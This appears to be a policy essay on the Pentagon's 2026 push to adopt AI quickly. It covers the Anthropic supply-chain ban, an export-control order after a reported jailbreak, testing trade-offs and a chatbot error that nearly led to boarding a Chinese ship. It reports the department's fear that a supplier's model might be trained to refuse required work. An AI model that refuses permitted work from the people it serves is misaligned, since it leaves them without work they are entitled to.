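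Hegseth had also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under a second, broader law, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. The court accepted that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department needed, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the court reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the department can't use AI that stays "trapped in amber".

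This is a much better argument than the one about disabling software in mid-operation, and it follows from the strategy itself. The faster the Pentagon updates its AI, the more it depends on the companies that make it. If it wants every new model within 30 days, it has to trust whatever the supplier has put into each one, because it has less time to check. It would have little to fear from its supplier if it kept the same model for three years.

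But that is true of every supplier. In the California case, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Testing each version and using several suppliers would address the problem better than excluding one company.

Michael wants several suppliers. Around the start of May, the department announced agreements with eight American companies to put AI on its Secret and Top Secret networks. In September he told reporters that relying on one model would have been a mistake even without the dispute, since any company can fall behind. He is right, but this weakens his case for the ban. If commanders have eight suppliers, they can use another company's model for the few tasks that Anthropic forbids, such as autonomous weapons, and still use Anthropic's for work like writing exercise orders. Michael could answer that contractors build models deep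 into larger systems, where an officer can't switch models at will. That objection has some force for those systems.

#### What the ban cost in time

The department spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before giving it a Top Secret clearance, then more than six months removing its models. On 10 September, Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers. The move already included Maven, Palantir's system that helps officers follow a battle and choose targets. He said Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT models "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster. If he was right, the troops lost little by the change. But engineers had spent half a year replacing working models, time they could have used to add new capabilities.

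In mid-July the Air Force told many of the largest contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their weapons and control software by 1 September or risk losing all their business with the Pentagon. Within a month they heard that they could ignore this for now, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). Meanwhile, the National Security Agency kept using Anthropic's Mythos model. Its senior officials argued that repairing weaknesses in the Pentagon's networks would be far harder without Mythos. Such repair work is Michael's best example of why a lead of a few months over China matters, and the government depended on the company it had banned to do it.

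The ban remains in force. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Michael said in October that Anthropic's return to the Pentagon was not up for discussion.

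### Export controls as a threat

He said this in the interview in which he threatened AI companies with export controls. Asked whether such controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line, Michael said they were (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). He cited past limits on exporting encryption and added that the government has other tools, including the Justice Department. He is a vice chair of Trump's task force on superintelligence and is responsible for its dealings with the labs, so they have reason to take the threat seriously.

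In June 2026 officials ordered Anthropic to limit foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company suspended both models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order*). Michael said the government had learned that someone had "jailbroken" a model, or bypassed its safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to withdraw it. He said the company was under export controls within two hours.

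There is a reasonable case for acting fast. A model that is very good at breaking into networks could help Chinese hackers as much as anyone, and export controls exist to keep dangerous technology from foreigners. But the order affected Americans too, because both models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days, as Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. More than 30 people from industry and universities signed a letter against the order. Kelley (2026) reported in *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic's AI model* that the signers cited international competition and the need to repair networks.

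Eighteen days is short compared with a lead of several months, so the direct harm to the US in its race with China was probably small. The damage to trust may last longer. Michael had warned that a supplier might cut off the military's software without notice, and then the government's own order took two leading American models offline with almost no notice. Anyone who builds a system on a commercial model now has to allow for a cutoff by either the supplier or the government.

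The threat could also discourage the companies that Michael most wants to attract. In Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argues that the September ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, expected whoever replaced Anthropic to face the same choice of agreeing or being treated as a national security threat. Large suppliers don't seem deterred so far, since the eight agreements came two months after Hegseth's designation. The effect on start-ups is harder to measure because nobody tracks which companies decided not to bid.

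## How much risk to accept for speed

Michael wants the department to accept more error in exchange for speed, and the AI acceleration strategy turns that view into policy. Its central claim is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth signed the memorandum, so the words are his and not Michael's. He offered no evidence for the claim and did not define "alignment", which could mean at least three things here:

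- how far an AI system does what its users intend, which is what AI researchers mean by the word;
- agreement between offices and policies. Hegseth uses the word this way elsewhere in the memorandum, for instance when he orders that existing AI guidance "aligns with" his directives;
- the match between a model's values and the department's. He also complains about models with "ideological 'tuning'".

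The third reading is unlikely, because Hegseth wants to keep such models out. On the second, the sentence is ordinary management advice not to wait until every office agrees. The first is the most natural, since "imperfect alignment" is a stock phrase in AI research, and it is also the most worrying. But whichever reading is right, people will start using systems while knowing less about how they fail, because the Department of War separately tells officials in its memorandum to remove "blockers" in testing and certification.

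Michael has said much less about error than about speed. At the Hudson Institute, he said that America would use AI to help people decide, not to replace them. During the dispute with Anthropic in February 2026, he told CBS News that "at some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing". He also said the department had offered to acknowledge its existing policy on autonomous weapons in writing. Trust in the military is a fair answer to the fear that officers will misuse AI on purpose, but it doesn't address Amodei's worry that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

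### Which rules can go

Hegseth told officials to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war". This is hard to reconcile with Michael's later remark at Hudson that the department could save its biggest risks for a war over Taiwan. If officials already accept wartime risks in peacetime, they can take little additional risk when a war comes.

Before a system can run on a military network, an official has to sign a security approval called an "authorization to operate", which can take months. To speed this up, Hegseth wants offices to accept one another's approvals instead of repeating the checks. This is mostly sensible, because a second office that repeats the same scan learns little. But the approval doesn't cover whether a system's answers are right, and a chatbot that is good enough for drafting job adverts may not be good enough for identifying a ship's cargo.

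The Barrier Removal Board, which Michael's office runs, has broader powers. Every month it can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute, including testing requirements. Michael also oversees the projects' pace, so he can waive the rules that slow him down. Hegseth gave nobody the job of arguing to keep a rule.

So it matters which safeguards Congress has put into law. The law of war binds American forces through treaties and military criminal law. Federal law also requires agencies to secure their computer systems and major weapons to undergo realistic tests before full production. Other safeguards are internal department rules, including the detailed steps of a security approval, the ethical principles for AI, the legal review of new weapons and the directive on autonomous weapons.

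Most of the statutory protection for testing covers weapons, and an analyst's chatbot is not a weapon, even if its answer leads armed people to board a ship. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that some Democrats in Congress have pressed the department on whether AI contributed to mistakes in the Iran war. A promise to obey the law doesn't settle that question, because the law sets few requirements for how accurate such a tool must be.

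#### The weapons directive and the testers

The department last revised its 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, in January 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the Deputy Secretary can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need.

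The directive stayed in force after the January strategy, at least at first. OpenAI's agreement with the department, made at the end of February 2026, cited the 2023 version. Congress has required the department to report changes to the directive but hasn't forbidden them. Hegseth has also ordered the CDAO to bring all AI guidance into line with his memorandum. Michael offered Anthropic a written acknowledgement of the directive as a safeguard, but the department could still rewrite the directive.

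A safeguard required by statute can also be weakened. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to evaluate their own weapons. The law requires a director but doesn't fix the number of staff. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office from 94 people to 46, saying that a review had found redundant work and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. Michael had been in his job for about a week, and the office does not report to him.

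That office mainly tests weapons, so we can infer little from the cut about who checks chatbots. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) look at the wider capacity for testing AI and point out that the department added suppliers to its most classified networks without a matching increase in evaluation staff, test infrastructure or lawyers.

### Comparing two losses

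Hegseth's sentence compares two expected losses. The expected loss from delay is the number of weeks lost multiplied by what the tool would have been worth each week. The expected loss from error is a longer product:

number of reports × share with a serious error × share of errors that review misses × harm per error

As a hypothetical example, suppose analysts write 1,000 AI-assisted reports a week, one of which contains a serious error, and reviewers catch 90% of such errors. One bad report then slips through about every ten weeks. If analysts write ten times as many reports and reviewers still catch 90% of the errors, one slips through about every week. Reviewers would have to catch 99% to get back to one every ten weeks.

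This alone isn't an argument against speed, because ten times as many reports should also do about ten times as much good. Scale becomes a problem when review gets worse as volume grows, or when a single error can do more harm than any number of useful reports could make up for.

Review probably does get worse. In an interview with GZERO Media (2026), the reporter Katrina Manson said that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day without large language models and 5,000 with them, and that the ability to cross-check was declining. If checking one target properly takes ten minutes (another invented figure), 1,000 targets a day need about 21 people working eight-hour shifts, and 5,000 need about 104. A headquarters can add computing power in an afternoon, but adding 83 trained analysts would take longer.

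People also check less carefully as they get used to a tool. Defense One (2026) described a Wharton study in which people using language models spent less and less time examining the results, and relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers called this "cognitive surrender". If the reviewers in the example went from catching 90% of errors to catching half, five bad reports would slip through every week instead of one.

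#### Is a month of testing worth it?

The department usually has to decide whether to test a model a little longer, and only rarely whether to use AI at all. Suppose that at the larger volume, 10,000 reports a week, one bad report goes undetected each week, and that four more weeks of testing would halve the errors. The delay would cut the number of undetected bad reports in a year from 52 to 24, but analysts would lose 40,000 AI-assisted reports while they wait. The delay is worth it if one undetected error does more harm than about 1,400 reports do good.

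For summaries of travel expenses, that is doubtful. For intelligence that could lead to an armed boarding, the delay is almost certainly worth it.

The calculation also provides a good argument for Michael's side, because testing is less useful when models change quickly. If a better model replaces this one after 12 weeks, the same month of testing prevents only eight bad reports, and the break-even point rises to 5,000. But the department can usually keep the old model running while it tests the new one. Then it loses only the difference in quality between the two models for a month, rather than 40,000 reports.

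So Hegseth's claim can be true of one use of AI and false of another. Its main flaw is that he applies it to everything from office work to what he calls "kill chain execution."

### The Chinese ship

In September 2026, CNN described a dangerous intelligence error in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). A report that circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran, falsely stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts of a nuclear weapons program.

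The report was false. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. This second step may have done as much damage as the first, because the familiar format made a chatbot's guess look like an intelligence agency's work.

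The military started to act on the report. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely, discovered how the analyst had made it and called off the operation. Four people familiar with the episode described it to CNN, and one said it "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying.

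The Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions. An official later neither confirmed nor denied the story, telling the Daily Beast that the department does not comment on "specific intelligence reports, alleged operational planning, or ongoing military assessments" (Ornedo, 2026, *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*).

The evidence isn't strong enough to blame the strategy, as Ornedo's headline does. Nobody has said publicly whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, let alone whether the analyst had it because of Hegseth's memorandum. Analysts might well have used chatbots in spring 2026 even without the strategy. People also caught the mistake before anyone boarded the ship.

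They caught the error very late, though. The analyst missed it, and so did everyone who read the report before the aircraft took off. The last check worked after several earlier ones had failed, and no one would want to reach a 90% catch rate that way.

American intelligence has also made nearly the same mistake without AI. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. American warships followed it for weeks, but inspectors who searched it in Saudi Arabia found none. China was furious, but there was no war. An armed boarding during a war would have been more dangerous, but the *Yinhe* case is still a reason to treat "almost started a war" with some caution. It is also a reason to compare analysts who use AI with analysts who don't, though nobody has published an error rate for either group.

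More troubling, CNN's sources said that similar mistakes had happened before and that there were no joint guidelines for catching them, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. The department still has principles that require its AI to be traceable and reliable, but Schuler notes that different organisations use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what AI produces. One of CNN's sources told Cohen that there was "no real guidance" on how keeping a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths. A person read the ship report at every stage, but at most stages this made no difference.

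### What delay costs

The best case for speed is that slow adoption also kills people. Marines in Iraq asked for more than 1,000 mine-resistant vehicles in February 2005, but the Pentagon did not make them a priority until 2007, under Defense Secretary Robert Gates. In the meantime, roadside bombs killed hundreds of Americans, many of them in lighter vehicles. Once Gates pushed for them, the department ordered several designs at once and tested them while factories were building them. Some rolled over too easily, and engineers fixed what they could as they went, but few people now think Gates should have waited.

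A case from the Iran war supports the same conclusion. In late February 2026, an American missile hit a school in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, later cited this strike and the Chinese ship when they asked that inspectors general get unrestricted access to investigate. Their letter referred to public reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated map data, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026).

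But the people who spoke to Semafor for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed human error. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that investigators found that officers missed an intelligence analyst's note saying the target was a school, and that the military's computer systems did not share information. Software that showed the note to the right officer might have saved those children. On that account, the Minab strike is at least as good a reason to improve military AI as to use less of it.

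Hegseth also argues that people learn about a system by using it. He wants to put AI in operators' hands, gather feedback "within days not years" and keep pushing updates. Laboratory tests can't cover everything that three million people will ask a chatbot, and it is much better to discover a weakness during an exercise than in combat off Taiwan.

Kane and Chaudhry accept much of this. They think it was "necessary, but insufficient" for the Pentagon to clear away old barriers. They object that the department has not built the means to evaluate what it buys. Testers could approve older military AI once because it did one task and stayed the same. Generative models do many tasks and keep changing, so they need continuous testing, and operators need training in when to trust them.

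Some of their weaker evidence comes from HalluLens, a benchmark on which frontier models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Those figures date from April 2025 and describe models several generations old, and newer models make fewer such mistakes. The questions also tested recall from training, whereas an analyst usually gives a model documents to read. But the chatbot in the ship case had documents and still went wrong.

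Their criticism of the 30-day target is stronger. They argue that if nobody has mapped how a model fails, its users will learn not to trust it and will work around it, so rushing a model out can slow its adoption. They also warn of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine because its answer looks precise. The same unit could easily have both problems, trusting a model too much until it makes a bad mistake and too little afterwards.

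The White House has since repeated the department's approach in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026. The memorandum again calls for new models within about a month. One of its four pillars is "assurance", meaning that AI should be reliable, controllable and lawful, but Kane and Chaudhry note that it assigns no office or money to this work. An official who skips some testing to meet the deadline may therefore never be held to account.

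That difference also weakens the argument about learning from use. When a mine-resistant vehicle rolled over, everyone nearby knew and somebody reported it, but a false intelligence report looks just like a true one. To learn from it, someone has to notice the error, record it and warn every other office that uses a similar tool. If CNN's sources are right that similar errors came before the one about the Chinese ship, the military failed to learn from them. Kane and Chaudhry add that the department missed its July date for the first demonstrations of the strategy's main projects, which were also meant to produce lessons.

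Requiring analysts to label AI-assisted conclusions and link each one to its original source would add a few minutes to each report. With that rule, the first reader of the ship report could have seen that the claim about nuclear parts came from a chatbot. Such measures barely slow adoption, and the department could require them without settling whether Hegseth's sentence is true.

### Where Michael wants caution

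Michael does ask for care when someone else might misuse a model. At a Washington Post event on 4 June 2026, the day before Trump signed the presidential memorandum, Michael said he was worried about the "cyber weapons" that AI companies were releasing, such as Anthropic's Mythos. He said the companies knew their models could become weapons and had a responsibility "to be careful and thoughtful about what they're doing" (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*).

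This is consistent with his case for speed. A hacker using Mythos to break into a hospital is a different problem from an American analyst trusting a wrong answer, and a person can reasonably want companies to guard against the first while the military moves quickly. Careful companies also help the department, because the 30 days start only when a model becomes public, after the developer has run its own tests.

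Those tests cover only part of what the military needs, however. A developer can check whether its model will help a stranger write malicious code, but it can't check whether the model reads classified signals intelligence correctly, because it has no access to that material. Only the government can do that testing. Michael accepts that a company should take its time when one mistake with a model could do enormous harm. The same reasoning applies to his department when it uses a model to decide which ship to board.
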